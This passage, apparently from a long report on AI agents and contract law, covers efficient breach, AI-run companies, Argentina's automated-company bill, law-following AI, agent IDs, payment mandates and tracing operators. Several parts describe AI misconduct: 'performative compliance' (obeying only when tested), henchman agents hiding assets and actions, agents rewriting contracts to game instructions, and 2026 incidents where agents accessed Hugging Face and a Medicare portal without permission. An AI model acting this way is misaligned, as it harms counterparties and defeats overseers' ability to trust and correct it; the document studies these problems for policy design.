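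Salib and Goldstein had already gone further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which proposes that AI systems should hold property and make contracts themselves. The paper is about powerful AI systems whose goals differ from ours. Under current law, people may switch off such a system whenever they discover its goals, and the system has no lawful way to pursue them, so each side has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties end up worse off because neither can trust the other.

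They think contracts can make conflict between people and AI systems less likely. If an AI system can trade with people and keep what it earns, both sides gain from each deal and can expect to gain from later ones. An attack would end this trade, so both the system and the people who might otherwise have switched it off have more to lose. For this to work, courts must enforce contracts in both directions. A person won't pay an AI system in advance if it can break its promise without legal consequences, and the system won't work first if the person can refuse to pay.

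Under this proposal the AI system would own the money it might lose. In an A-corp the human owners could take the profits at any time, so the AI managers might have little reason to protect that money. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners could pay the AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's property for their own goals.

The argument was designed to prevent violence between humans and AI systems, and it applies less to an ordinary sale. A system that values future trade as a whole may still cheat one buyer who will never return. The essay by soniafpearson raises two other concerns, that the AI systems that care most about money would end up owning the most, and that fines would let agents pay to behave badly. For breach of contract, legal economists want agents to have that option, as long as they pay the buyer's whole loss.

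### How the money can still run out

An A-corp can't lose more than it has. If it owns 10 and owes the buyer 50, it has the same reason to accept an offer of 120 as any other seller with 10. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to have different amounts of capital, and think that counterparties in large deals may refuse to deal with those that look unable to pay. A buyer of a $40 item will rarely check whether the seller can pay.

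The company's owner can also withdraw the money before the buyer gets to court. Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner who disliked how its AI managers were using the company's property might take everything out as dividends and close the company. Courts can reverse some payments that a debtor makes to escape its creditors, but the buyer has to bring a further claim and find the money. A deposit avoids this problem because a third party holds it. It also keeps the money away from the company's other creditors, who could otherwise be paid first.

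Some agents may keep their wealth in cryptocurrency that courts can't reach. In an essay, soniafpearson replies that agents still need computing power, hardware and energy, which people sell for ordinary money through companies that the law can reach. That dependence limits what an agent can do with its cryptocurrency, but it doesn't compensate the buyer for a breach.

Copying creates a problem that a seller with a single item doesn't have. Suppose an A-corp has 10,000 open contracts like the one in the example and assets of 100,000. If it breaks one contract to accept an offer of 120, it gains 20 and pays 50 in damages, so it delivers. If it breaks all 10,000, it gains 200,000 and owes 500,000. Provided that it pays out the proceeds before the buyers can claim them, it can pay only 100,000 of those damages, so it comes out 100,000 ahead and the buyers lose 400,000 between them. Any plan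 to break more than 5,000 contracts at this price is profitable, although each breach on its own would lose money.

Ten thousand copies of one agent, with the same instructions and the same news of a rise in prices, might well break their contracts on the same afternoon, which ten thousand clerks would be unlikely to do. A separate deposit of 50 for each contract would make this unprofitable, but it would tie up 500,000 instead of 100,000.

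A principal could also put each contract into its own A-corp with almost no money in it. Arbel and colleagues think registration fees and the need to provide capital would discourage this, and note that AT&T hasn't split itself into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But a new online seller may not have a reputation to protect, as AT&T does. To deter such a seller, the fees would have to be large compared with what it could gain from a breach.

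### Argentina's proposal and Harari's objection

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for "automated companies" on 29 May 2026, as part of a wider reform of company law, according to La Nación's *Cómo surgió la polémica entre Javier Milei, Yuval Harari*. President Javier Milei promoted the idea in the Financial Times, writing that AI systems that use their own judgment will take real risks, so companies run by them could not exist without limited liability. Human shareholders would be optional. Infobae's *Clima de Negocios* (2026) reports that he compared the plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in the early 1600s, which he credited with making Amsterdam the centre of world trade.

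The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that giving AI agents legal personality would be a mistake. He recalled that the Dutch company captured the port of Jayakarta in 1619, burned it down and built Batavia there as the seat of its empire. He wrote that Milei hoped to turn Buenos Aires into a new Amsterdam but risked turning it into a new Batavia. tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?* reports that he also warned that the threat of prison deters people from breaking the law but has no effect on AI. Milei answered that an AI agent that values its survival or its resources could fear bankruptcy, confiscation and forced liquidation.

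Harari's point about prison is important for fraud and violence but matters less for an ordinary breach of contract, because courts don't jail humans for that. A human seller who breaks a contract risks money and reputation, so a buyer needs to know whether an automated company would have enough of either to lose.

The bill is more cautious than Milei's article. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that each automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it. Arbel told CNA that the bill could also require AI agents to carry a digital ID when they deal with people and companies. Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros* reports that, under article 14, the company would be liable with its own assets ("con su patrimonio") for damage caused by its AI systems.

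If those assets come to 10, they cover only a fifth of what the company owes a buyer who has lost 50. A deposit of 50 with a third party would cover all of it.

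## The case for designing agents to keep their contracts

Deposits, bonds and insurance work by giving somebody money to lose. People also keep promises because they think they should. A shopkeeper who has promised the last cake to one customer may refuse a higher offer from another without thinking about a lawsuit. If engineers could build an AI agent that behaved this way, a buyer would have less reason to worry that the seller couldn't pay damages.

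In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose building agents that obey the law even when disobeying it would help their principals. They argue that compliance need not depend on penalties alone, because people design AI agents. They draw on the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who named four constraints on behaviour: markets, social norms, laws that threaten punishment, and the design of the things people use. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers even when no police are nearby.

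O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into computer code, the approach earlier writers imagined, because current AI models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language. They want agents to have a general motivation to obey the law, and they want the law to impose duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights. They point out that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could foresee a murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to. An agent's developers and users would remain responsible for making sure it follows the law.

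### The bad man and the very bad man

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever their principals would gain from it. A henchman may still obey most laws most of the time, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman to Holmes's bad man, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Their alternative comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who described an "internal point of view" towards rules. People who take this view use a rule to guide their own conduct and to judge other people's, whether or not they think the rule is morally right. Chess players take this view of the rule that bishops move diagonally, and don't ask what would happen to them if they broke it. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system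 can hold such an attitude, but the proposal only requires an agent that acts as if it did.

In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues cite the philosopher David Luban, who distinguishes Holmes's bad man from a "very bad man" who "violates a contract and refuses to pay the fine", and then obstructs attempts to collect it. They say that AI henchmen, on Luban's reading, are closer to the very bad man.

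This distinction is especially important for contracts. Suppose again that a seller has promised an item for 100 to a buyer who values it at 150. A bad man follows the theory of efficient breach by selling the item to a rival for 180 and paying the buyer 50 in damages. A very bad man makes the same sale but hides the money to avoid paying damages. O'Keefe and colleagues expect henchmen to be good at this, since they could erase their memories, work across borders using software that conceals their identity, and use complicated financial arrangements to keep a principal's assets from creditors. They might even hide their actions from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowledge of them.

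A seller that has only 10 and hands over all of it falls between the two. It doesn't obstruct anyone, but the buyer still loses 40.

### How far the proposal goes

O'Keefe and colleagues make their strongest claims about high-stakes uses of AI, above all in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. They most want agents to obey constitutional law and the central parts of criminal law, and they add basic tort law. They list breach of contract among the unlawful things people can do by computer, but they don't say that agents must always keep contracts. They leave open which other laws should bind an agent. They think a duty to obey every law may be too burdensome, that agents should perhaps be able to take some legal risks, and that the case for requiring law-following agents outside high-stakes settings is uncertain.

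Even this limited proposal would prevent some broken contracts. American law generally treats a promise made with no intention of keeping it as fraud. Criminal and tort law therefore forbid an agent to take 100 from a buyer for an item that it already plans to sell to someone else. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a program may not have intentions in the legal sense. They suggest that the legal test could instead be whether an agent makes false statements when it tries to obtain other people's property.

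One argument for the original proposal gives only weak support for extending it to an agent that promises honestly and later gets a better offer. Under agency law, human agents need not obey unlawful orders and are personally liable for unlawful acts they carry out, and O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be under similar constraints. But an employee who cancels a contract on the employer's instructions ordinarily breaks no duty to the other side, because only the employer is a party to the contract. An AI agent that refused to cancel would therefore be more constrained than the employee it replaced.

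It is also unclear what following the law would require. If Markovits and Schwartz are right that a commercial seller promises either to deliver or to pay, an agent that sells to the rival and makes sure the buyer receives 50 has kept the contract. If the seller promises to deliver, the agent has broken it. Under either reading, a seller that neither delivers nor pays breaks the contract, so an agent designed to respect contracts should at least refuse to do that.

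Contracts are in one respect easier for an agent to follow than criminal law, because a breach usually does not depend on what the party knew or intended. Many crimes do depend on this, and it is hard to establish for software.

### What developers have told their models

Some AI companies already give their models written instructions about the law. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It required models to "comply with applicable laws" and prohibited them from "directly taking illegal actions". Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list of principles used in training its Claude models, favoured responses least associated with "any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". Companies revise these documents, so the current rules may differ.

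Neither passage settles what an agent should do with an offer of 180. People don't usually call cancelling an order and paying damages "illegal", although on the ordinary view of contracts it breaches a legal duty. The word "fraudulent" covers an agent that never meant to deliver, but not one that changes its plans. O'Keefe and colleagues also caution that it is unclear how well the companies' models follow the law in practice.

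A draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI came closer to covering contracts. It listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should consider, and defined it partly as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have. Those duties could include keeping a contract, but "reasonable regard" might still allow a seller to break a contract and pay damages.

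### Three rules for an agent with a better offer

A developer who wanted an agent to respect contracts would need a more precise rule. O'Keefe and colleagues did not propose the three rules compared here.

- **Always perform:** the agent delivers unless the buyer releases the seller from the contract.
- **Pay first:** the agent breaks the contract only if its principal chooses to and the buyer is certain to receive full compensation.
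- **Lowest cost:** the agent breaks the contract whenever it expects the seller to gain more than it will have to pay.

Suppose a rival offers either 180 or 120, and the seller has either 50 or 10 from which the buyer could collect damages. A court is certain to order payment if the seller breaks the contract. For now, the seller can't use the rival's money to pay the buyer.

| Rule | Offer of 180, funds of 50 | Offer of 180, funds of 10 | Offer of 120, funds of 50 | Offer of 120, funds of 10 |
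|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always perform | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers |
| Pay first | Sells to rival, buyer gets 50 | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers |
| Lowest cost | Sells to rival, buyer gets 50 | Sells to rival, buyer gets 10 | Delivers | Sells to rival, buyer gets 10 |

With funds of 50, the pay-first and lowest-cost rules lead to the same decisions. With funds of 10, the lowest-cost agent sells to the rival whether the price is 120 or 180, and leaves the buyer 40 short. The sale at 120 also wastes 30. The other two rules prevent that sale, but they also prevent the sale at 180, which would have created 30 of value.

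The seller can recover that 30 by buying a release, as it would if the buyer could get a court order for the item. Any payment between 50 and 80 leaves both sides better off, and they might again agree on 65.

The seller doesn't need savings to buy the release. The rival can pay 180 to a third party, which sends 65 to the buyer and 115 to the seller once the buyer has agreed and the rival has received the item. A pay-first agent could use the same arrangement to guarantee the buyer 50, so it could also accept the offer of 180 with only 10 in the bank. Under both rules, the rival's payment can fund the buyer's compensation, as long as the seller can't take the money first.

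Telling an agent to count damages in full would not be enough. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss agents that decide what is legal by predicting how a court would rule, without considering whether they could bribe a judge or hide evidence. Such an agent would expect an order to pay 50 even if nobody was likely to trace the seller. If it weighed that 50 against the gain from breach, it would refuse an offer of 120. But it would accept 180, and if the seller had only 10, the buyer would still lose 40.

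The pay-first rule has its own weakness, because someone has to decide what full compensation is. An agent that underestimates the buyer's loss will accept some wasteful offers, just as a seller does when courts award too little. Under the always-perform rule, the buyer decides how much to accept, so the agent doesn't have to estimate the loss.

### When performance is wasteful or impossible

Bargaining over a release can fail. If a rival offers 170 and the buyer holds out for 75, the seller will deliver, and the parties lose the 20 that selling to the rival would have created. The rival may also withdraw before the buyer answers. Two AI agents might negotiate a release in seconds, which would make such failures less common, but speed doesn't help if the buyer is bluffing about what the item is worth to it.

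The parties can avoid some of this by agreeing on a release price when they make the contract. If the contract lets the seller withdraw by paying 50 in advance, an always-perform agent can accept an offer of 180 without further negotiation. This gives the same result as the pay-first rule, except that the buyer has agreed to the sum.

Rising costs are a harder problem. Suppose the seller hasn't yet bought the item, and the wholesale price has risen to 170. Delivery would cost the seller 70 more than the contract price and would waste 20, because the buyer values the item at only 150. A rich seller could offer the buyer between 50 and 70 for a release. A seller with 10 can't afford the item or the release, and there is no rival's money to pay for either, so its agent can't keep the contract however strongly it is disposed to.

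A well-designed agent would therefore have to choose its promises carefully. Before agreeing to sell something not yet in stock, it could check that the seller has enough money to buy the item if its price rises, or to compensate the buyer. This would prevent some breaches that no rule about better offers could, though it would also keep poor sellers out of some deals that would have gone well.

### Legal mistakes

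An agent designed to keep its contracts can still misunderstand them. It may fail to recognize that a few messages have created a contract, or wrongly decide that a fire at a warehouse excuses it from delivering. It could also refuse to cancel an order that its principal was entitled to cancel.

AI systems have become much better at legal reasoning. In the proceedings of a 2025 workshop on law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But exam questions give all the facts, whereas an agent running a shop may have to work out whether a supplier's email changed the delivery date. The proceedings also describe problems with the texts models learn law from.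 Even briefs from the largest law firms often contain errors, and judges' opinions often omit some of the reasoning behind a decision.

When the agent is unsure, it could ask a human lawyer, but asking about every legal question would make it much slower, and for a $40 sale the lawyer's fee would exceed the value of the contract. Asking the buyer costs less. If the buyer agrees to a later delivery date, that settles the matter, even if the original contract was unclear.

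An agent designed to keep its contracts will still break some by mistake. If it wrongly believes that it has an excuse in one contract out of every hundred, it will break 100 of 10,000 contracts while trying to keep them all. The buyers in those 100 contracts need compensation as much as they would after a deliberate breach, so better design reduces the amount of money that must be available to pay an agent's damages but doesn't remove the need for it.

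### Can an agent be too obedient?

Laws often work tolerably well because nobody enforces them perfectly. The workshop proceedings note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. If software applied every rule all the time, rules that had done little harm could become oppressive, even though legislators never expected such strict enforcement.

This objection is weaker for contracts than for traffic laws, because a seller can ask the buyer for permission to deliver late, while a driver has no one to ask for permission to speed. An agent that keeps its side of a contract also doesn't have to insist that the other side do the same. It could deliver on time every week and still accept a customer's late payment.

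Treating every written term as binding is more dangerous when one side wrote the contract and the other had no real chance to change it. Suppose a customer's agent cancels a subscription and finds a clause that imposes a $500 fee. A court might strike out the clause as a penalty, but an agent that treated every term as binding would pay. A company with less obedient agents could then profit from terms it could not have enforced in court. Agents should therefore keep only the promises that a court would enforce.

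To keep its contracts, an agent has to interpret the law as well as the contract. The unresolved questions in O'Keefe and colleagues' account of the workshop include whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and how it should handle rules that divide benefits between consumers and companies. A developer would have to make some of these choices, and every copy of the agent would then apply them.

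### Competition from less scrupulous agents

O'Keefe and colleagues describe each law-following constraint as a tax on the principal's goals. A seller with funds of 10 would make an extra 10 by accepting an offer of 120 and paying its 10 in damages. If the offer were 180, it would make an extra 70 this way, but only 15 if it bought a release for 65. Sellers who keep their contracts may therefore lose business to sellers with lowest-cost agents, and developers may have less reason to build agents that keep contracts.

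Buyers can change this if they can tell the two kinds of agent apart. Suppose the contract price is 100, a rival offers 120 for one contract in ten, and no better offers arrive. A seller with a lowest-cost agent and funds of 10 receives an average of 101 per contract after paying damages, and its buyers gain an average of 46. A seller with an always-perform agent can charge 102 and receive it every time, and its buyers gain 48. Both sides do better with the always-perform agent because the item never goes to a rival who values it less than the buyer does.

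A buyer will pay the extra 2 only if it believes that the agent will perform, and a dishonest seller can also claim that it will. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest digital IDs showing that an agent has met a minimum standard in tests of law-following. The government's agents could refuse to deal with agents without one, and private buyers could presumably do the same.

They also suggest that a person should be able to cancel a disadvantageous contract if an AI henchman induced them to make it. This would help someone trapped in a bad deal but do little for the buyer who wanted the item. A buyer who cancels a contract to pay 100 for something worth 150 gives up a gain of 50. If the buyer had paid in advance, it would have a right to its 100 back, but the seller has only 10.

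A law could require every seller to use a law-following agent, which would stop honest sellers from losing business to dishonest ones. O'Keefe and colleagues are uncertain about requiring private companies to prove that an agent follows the law before they deploy it, because this could restrict innovation and personal liberty. According to the workshop proceedings, such rules also tend to favour established companies. A small shop might find it as hard to pay for certification as to put up a deposit.

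### Compliance when nobody is watching

The most serious objection is that developers may not know how to build such an agent. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, but argues that nobody has shown how to make their compliance last. On this view, O'Keefe and colleagues give good reasons for preferring law to developers' own values as a standard for AI, but don't show that making an agent follow the law is technically easier.

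Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and stops when it thinks oversight has weakened. The paper cites experiments in which some models behaved differently when they believed they were being tested, and others in which models broke explicit instructions to achieve a goal. These experiments did not test whether agents keep ordinary sales contracts, but the same behavior would be especially damaging there. The main attraction of a law-following agent is that it should keep a contract even when there is no chance of enforcement. An agent that does so only when it expects someone to check may breach in the cases buyers can't detect.

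An agent might also satisfy the wording of its instructions while defeating their purpose. For example, an agent instructed never to break a contract, but rewarded in training for high profits, could start writing contracts that let the seller cancel at any time. It would then take every better offer without breaching. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent can follow the spirit of the law only if it can make moral and social judgments, which brings back the disagreements about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. American contract law offers some guidance by requiring parties to carry out a contract in good faith, but that duty does much less to control the terms a seller offers.

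The paper recommends testing agents in varied situations, including long conversations and attempts to mislead them, and continuing to test them once they are in use. It also suggests training models on many examples of lawful AI behaviour, so that obeying the law becomes part of how a model represents itself. Hernandez Delgado calls this a promising research direction but acknowledges that it has had little meaningful testing.

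Legal systems provide for people who break the law, and Hernandez Delgado thinks rules for AI agents should also provide for failures to comply. In Spain, some entities, such as investment funds, are not legal persons but have their own tax numbers and separate assets and can be sued. British authorised unit trusts are similar. An AI agent could have a comparable fund, perhaps made up of its computing budget or some of its revenue, and a court could order payment from it. A regulator could check the agent before it began trading and withdraw its permission if it kept breaking the law.

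Hernandez Delgado also asks why an agent would keep a contract from which it gains nothing. A draft proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil would reward the agent through trusted human intermediaries. They would make an enforceable contract with the counterparty, requiring it to give them an agreed benefit if the agent performed. They would promise to pass that benefit on to the agent, but no court would enforce that promise.

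## Whether the principal behind an agent can be found

Developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will keep its contracts, so it matters who its principal is. A buyer with no deposit or bond to claim against can collect damages only from a person or company it can identify. Summers wrote about defendants who escape being sued, and AI agents give people some new ways to do this.

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for the link between an AI system's actions and a human principal. They compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. To show how the link can break, they imagine a householder in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of the copies consult another company's model, and a group of small open-source agents joins in and uses an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI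 arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. A particular build of Claude is listed in the logs as having approved the arrangement, but nobody admits to running it, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

A principal can be hard to find even when nobody has hidden anything, but Arbel and colleagues expect people to hide their involvement as well, since starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing someone's identity or setting up a company. Even users who mean no harm would rather not be traceable in case something goes wrong.

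### Three things to prove

A buyer who sues over an AI agent's broken promise has to prove which agent made the promise, for whom it acted, and that the promise was within its authority. Suppose an agent promised the buyer an item for 100 and never delivered it, and the buyer has messages signed with a shop's name. The buyer must show that the shop's agent, not an impostor, sent them, find the person or company that runs the shop, and prove that the agent had actual or apparent authority to make the sale.

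Evidence that proves one point may not help prove another. For example, a server log can show that a certain agent sent a message at 3:14 without showing who employed it. A claimant can sometimes identify the employer from a bank record, but may still need other evidence of how much the employer allowed the agent to spend.

Finding the responsible principal is easier in one respect for a breach of contract than in the home network case. The buyer needs to know only who made the promise, while the FBI needs to know who caused the unauthorised access. If the shop's agent leaves the delivery to another company's agent, which sends the item to the wrong address and is then deleted, the shop still owes the buyer damages. The deletion is mostly a problem for the shop, which may want to recover its loss from that agent's principal.

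The principal is again hard to find when an agent several steps down the chain makes the promise. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of technical standards, finds that no system in use can prove cryptographically which person authorised a particular action at the third or fourth step of delegation. Schemes that check an agent before it starts work don't control what a second agent does when the first one passes the job on.

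### Refusing to deal with an unidentified agent

Buyers can avoid much of this trouble by asking who the seller is before they agree to a contract. If enough buyers refuse to deal with anonymous agents, honest sellers will identify themselves to get business.

HTTPS certificates let a browser check that it has reached the genuine site. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that these certificates became normal without any central authority enforcing them, partly because popular browsers warned people about sites that had none. Large companies could push for IDs on AI agents in the same way.

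Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Owns This Agent?* that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans, because they use many of the same accounts, networks and communications systems. For example, a shop that accepts cards has an account with a payment company, which will usually have checked who owns the shop. The buyer may also be able to reverse the card payment, though that would return only the price.

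But buyers may have good reason to deal with an anonymous seller. Suppose an identified seller charges 100 for an item and always delivers, which leaves the buyer 50 better off. An anonymous seller charges 80, payable on delivery, but fails to deliver one time in five. The buyer gains 70 when the item arrives, or 56 on average, so it chooses the anonymous seller. If that seller actually fails two times in five, the average gain is only 42, and the buyer would have done better with the identified seller. Refusal therefore protects buyers who know roughly how often anonymous sellers break their promises, and someone buying from a new shop usually doesn't know this.

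In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024), the legal economist Gillian Hadfield points out that a new company must register a name, an address and a person whom others can sue, while an AI agent can start doing business without any of these. She proposes a register of agents that take part in online transactions, a duty on anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration, and disclosure in every transaction of a person or business legally responsible for the agent, rather than leaving the choice to buyers. She accepts that an unregistered agent's actions may be traceable to a human, but expects tracing them to be neither cheap nor easy, and people enforce legal rules less often when enforcement costs more.

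A duty to check would be a nuisance for someone spending $40, unless a browser or payment app did the checking. It would also not help a customer who thought the seller's agent was a person. Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt their A-corps voluntarily. They suggest imposing legal requirements at points that are hard to avoid, such as access to American markets or computing power.

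### Agent IDs and registries

Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one conversation with one user. The ID would contain a unique string and would include or link to other information about the instance, such as a description of the system, certificates it has earned and past incidents. Two copies of the same agent would have different IDs, and a copy's ID could link to the ID of the agent that created it.

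Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent creates several others to make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the first agent, and from there to the user. They acknowledge that investigators could probably trace the calls through internet providers too, so in this case IDs might only save time. Saving time may be enough for contracts, since a buyer who has lost 50 will abandon a search that costs 60.

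An ID also has to be genuine and belong to the agent using it. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the buyer, forge a new one, or attach a real one to a different agent. Digital signatures and encrypted connections can prevent much of this, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that someone could still steal an ID, and Chan and colleagues note that an owner could lend one.

Even with a genuine ID, a buyer may not know whom to sue. The ID contents that Chan and colleagues tentatively recommend leave out the user's name. They think a user's identity may belong in an ID only when the stakes are high, and that perhaps only government authorities should be able to see it. A buyer would then have to ask a court to order the company running the agent to name its customer. This caution is reasonable because an ID that follows an agent from site to site could reveal a great deal about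 its user to advertisers and governments. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents handle money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use online services.

A registry proves which person or company has accepted responsibility for a registered agent, but the buyer also needs proof that the agent in the conversation is the registered one. Hadfield notes that a registry would need a rule for what counts as one agent, since software can run in many places at once, disappear and start again. The A-corp avoids this question by registering a company and giving it a certificate that its agents must present.

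*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a signed delegation, which resembles a power of attorney. The human owner signs a digital document that names the agent, lists what it may do and sets start and end dates for that authority. The owner can revoke the document early if the agent misbehaves. The document gives a buyer evidence about both the principal and the agent's authority, but the owner appears in it as a digital identifier, which somebody still has to connect to a legal name.

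Researchers increasingly agree about what such credentials should do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a way to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. It recommends credentials that expire and that an agent can't pass on, with new checks whenever the underlying model changes significantly. A buyer today can't count on a seller's agent having one.

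### Signed payment authorisations

Payment and technology companies have moved faster than legislators, because shops want to know that an agent's order is real before they send the goods. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three of the systems they have introduced:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission as a signed "mandate". The mandate includes a code calculated from the details of the purchase, so changing the price or the goods afterwards would make the code wrong. The system also returns a receipt.
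- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, gives agents and shops a standard way to complete a checkout.
- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify the identity of the agent that is placing the order.

A mandate is the most useful of these in a dispute about authority. If a customer says they never agreed to a non-refundable fare, the shop can produce a signed record of what they approved. The record proves only that somebody with the customer's key signed it, and that person could be a thief. Somebody might also copy a mandate and use it again, and *Provable Authority* reports that Lan and colleagues have added checks to Google's system to prevent this.

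Companies need a further check, because the person who gives an agent permission may lack the authority to do so. *Provable Authority* proposes comparing each transaction with the company's record of who may make which commitments on its behalf, including limits on each deal and on the total. Without a limit on the total, an agent allowed to spend 1,000 per order could place fifty orders of 900 each.

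All three systems concern purchases, and they mainly protect the shop. They help a shop whose customer's agent denies having placed an order, though a valid signature doesn't show that the signer can pay. They help much less when the shop's own agent takes an order and then sells the item to somebody else, because a customer's mandate proves what the customer agreed to pay but doesn't identify who promised to deliver. A shop that takes payment by direct crypto transfer needs none of these systems.

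### Tracing an agent through its model

When an agent has no ID, the company that hosts its AI model may still know whose account it uses. According to Chocron and colleagues, the injured party can see what the agent did but not which company's model it runs on. They say the model company has detailed logs linked to customer accounts but can't tell which of its many simultaneous sessions caused the harm.

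One proposal is to use a marker to link an agent to the account behind it. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts an unusual phrase or a made-up reference number into something the agent will read. The model company then searches its logs from a narrow period for the marker and finds the account. If the operator filters out strange phrases, the marker can instead be a combination of topic and tone that the agent needs to understand to do its job. In tests, simple markers identified the right session almost every time when the operator wasn't trying to avoid detection.

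This search has several limits for a buyer. The agent must still be reading messages, but the buyer may discover a breach months after the agent has stopped. The buyer's earlier messages might serve as a marker, but only if the model company still has the logs. The search also identifies only an account, which may belong to a software firm that supplies agents to hundreds of shops.

The method doesn't work for an agent whose operator runs the model on its own computers, because anyone can download an openly released model and use it without an account. Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their proposal. Agent IDs have a similar gap, because these agents have no hosting company to issue them. A shop could refuse to deal with these agents unless their operators obtained IDs elsewhere, but this again depends on the other party refusing.

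### How long tracing took in two incidents

Two incidents in 2026, neither of them a breach of contract, give some idea of how long it can take to trace an agent's actions to its operator. In both, agents that OpenAI was training or testing accessed another organisation's computers without permission. One incident affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the other affected a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

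| Event (2026) | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI connects it to its own agents | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI notifies the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company had established that AI agents were responsible, but it did not know which model they used or whether a hosting company would have a record of them. OpenAI was the operator, and its incident report shows that it did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer concerned about its own data. Three days later, the two companies found matching evidence in their separate investigations. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some earlier signals could have prompted a faster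 response.

The dates in the Medicare portal case come from press statements by the Australian government and OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the activity in a review it began after the Hugging Face incident. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the government says that OpenAI knew in August and that the first notice went to a general email inbox. The government's systems did not detect the access, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining about the delay.

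Tracing therefore took a week after the first intrusion ended. In the second incident, twelve weeks passed between the access and the notice, but for much of that time nobody was aware of a problem, and at least ten days passed after OpenAI knew. An ID on the agent might have shortened the search in July, but it would have done little for the Australian government because it wasn't looking for anyone.

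A buyer whose contract was breached usually starts with more information than Hugging Face had, including messages, an account name and often a payment record. But the buyer has fewer resources than Hugging Face, which could hire forensic specialists. In both incidents, the operator was a large company that investigated its own agents and reported what it found, which a seller trying to avoid paying damages would not do. Both incidents were also traced, so they can't show how often tracing fails.

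A twelve-week delay wouldn't normally prevent a lawsuit, since American law generally allows four years to sue over a sale of goods, but it would give a seller plenty of time to spend the money.

### What would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of disputed agent transactions that someone traces to a party able to pay. In the running example, a seller that gains 20 by accepting an offer of 120, and owes 50 in damages, is deterred if buyers trace at least 40% of such sellers and always collect in full from those they trace. If only 80% of traced cases end in payment, buyers must trace half of the sellers. At the same payment rate, if the offer is 140 and the seller gains 40, buyers must trace every seller.

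Existing work does not measure how often a breach by an AI agent can be traced to a principal able to pay damages. Arbel and colleagues and Chan and colleagues reason from hypothetical cases. Chocron and colleagues test how often a search finds the right session, but not whether the session's owner could pay. Marketplaces and payment companies could help estimate the figure by publishing how many complaints about agents they receive and how many they trace to a solvent business, though their records would omit unreported breaches.

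Researchers could fill part of that gap with test purchases. They could buy from a random sample of sellers that use AI agents, try to find each seller's legal name and assets using only what an ordinary customer can see, and record the time and cost. They should report results separately for sellers that take cards and those that take only crypto transfers, and for sellers using hosted models and those running their own. If they could identify nearly all the card-taking sellers within an hour but few of the others, ordinary liability might be enough for the first group, while buyers from the second would need a deposit.

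## What happens to breaches too small to sue over

Customers have no financial reason to make a claim when claiming costs more than they would recover, even if they know who the seller is. Suppose a large retailer's AI agents handle a million orders and short-change each customer by $8. Making a claim costs a customer $40, mostly in time, but one customer in 200 does it anyway out of annoyance or principle. The retailer pays all 5,000 claims in full, which comes to $40,000, and keeps $7.96 million of the $8 million it took.

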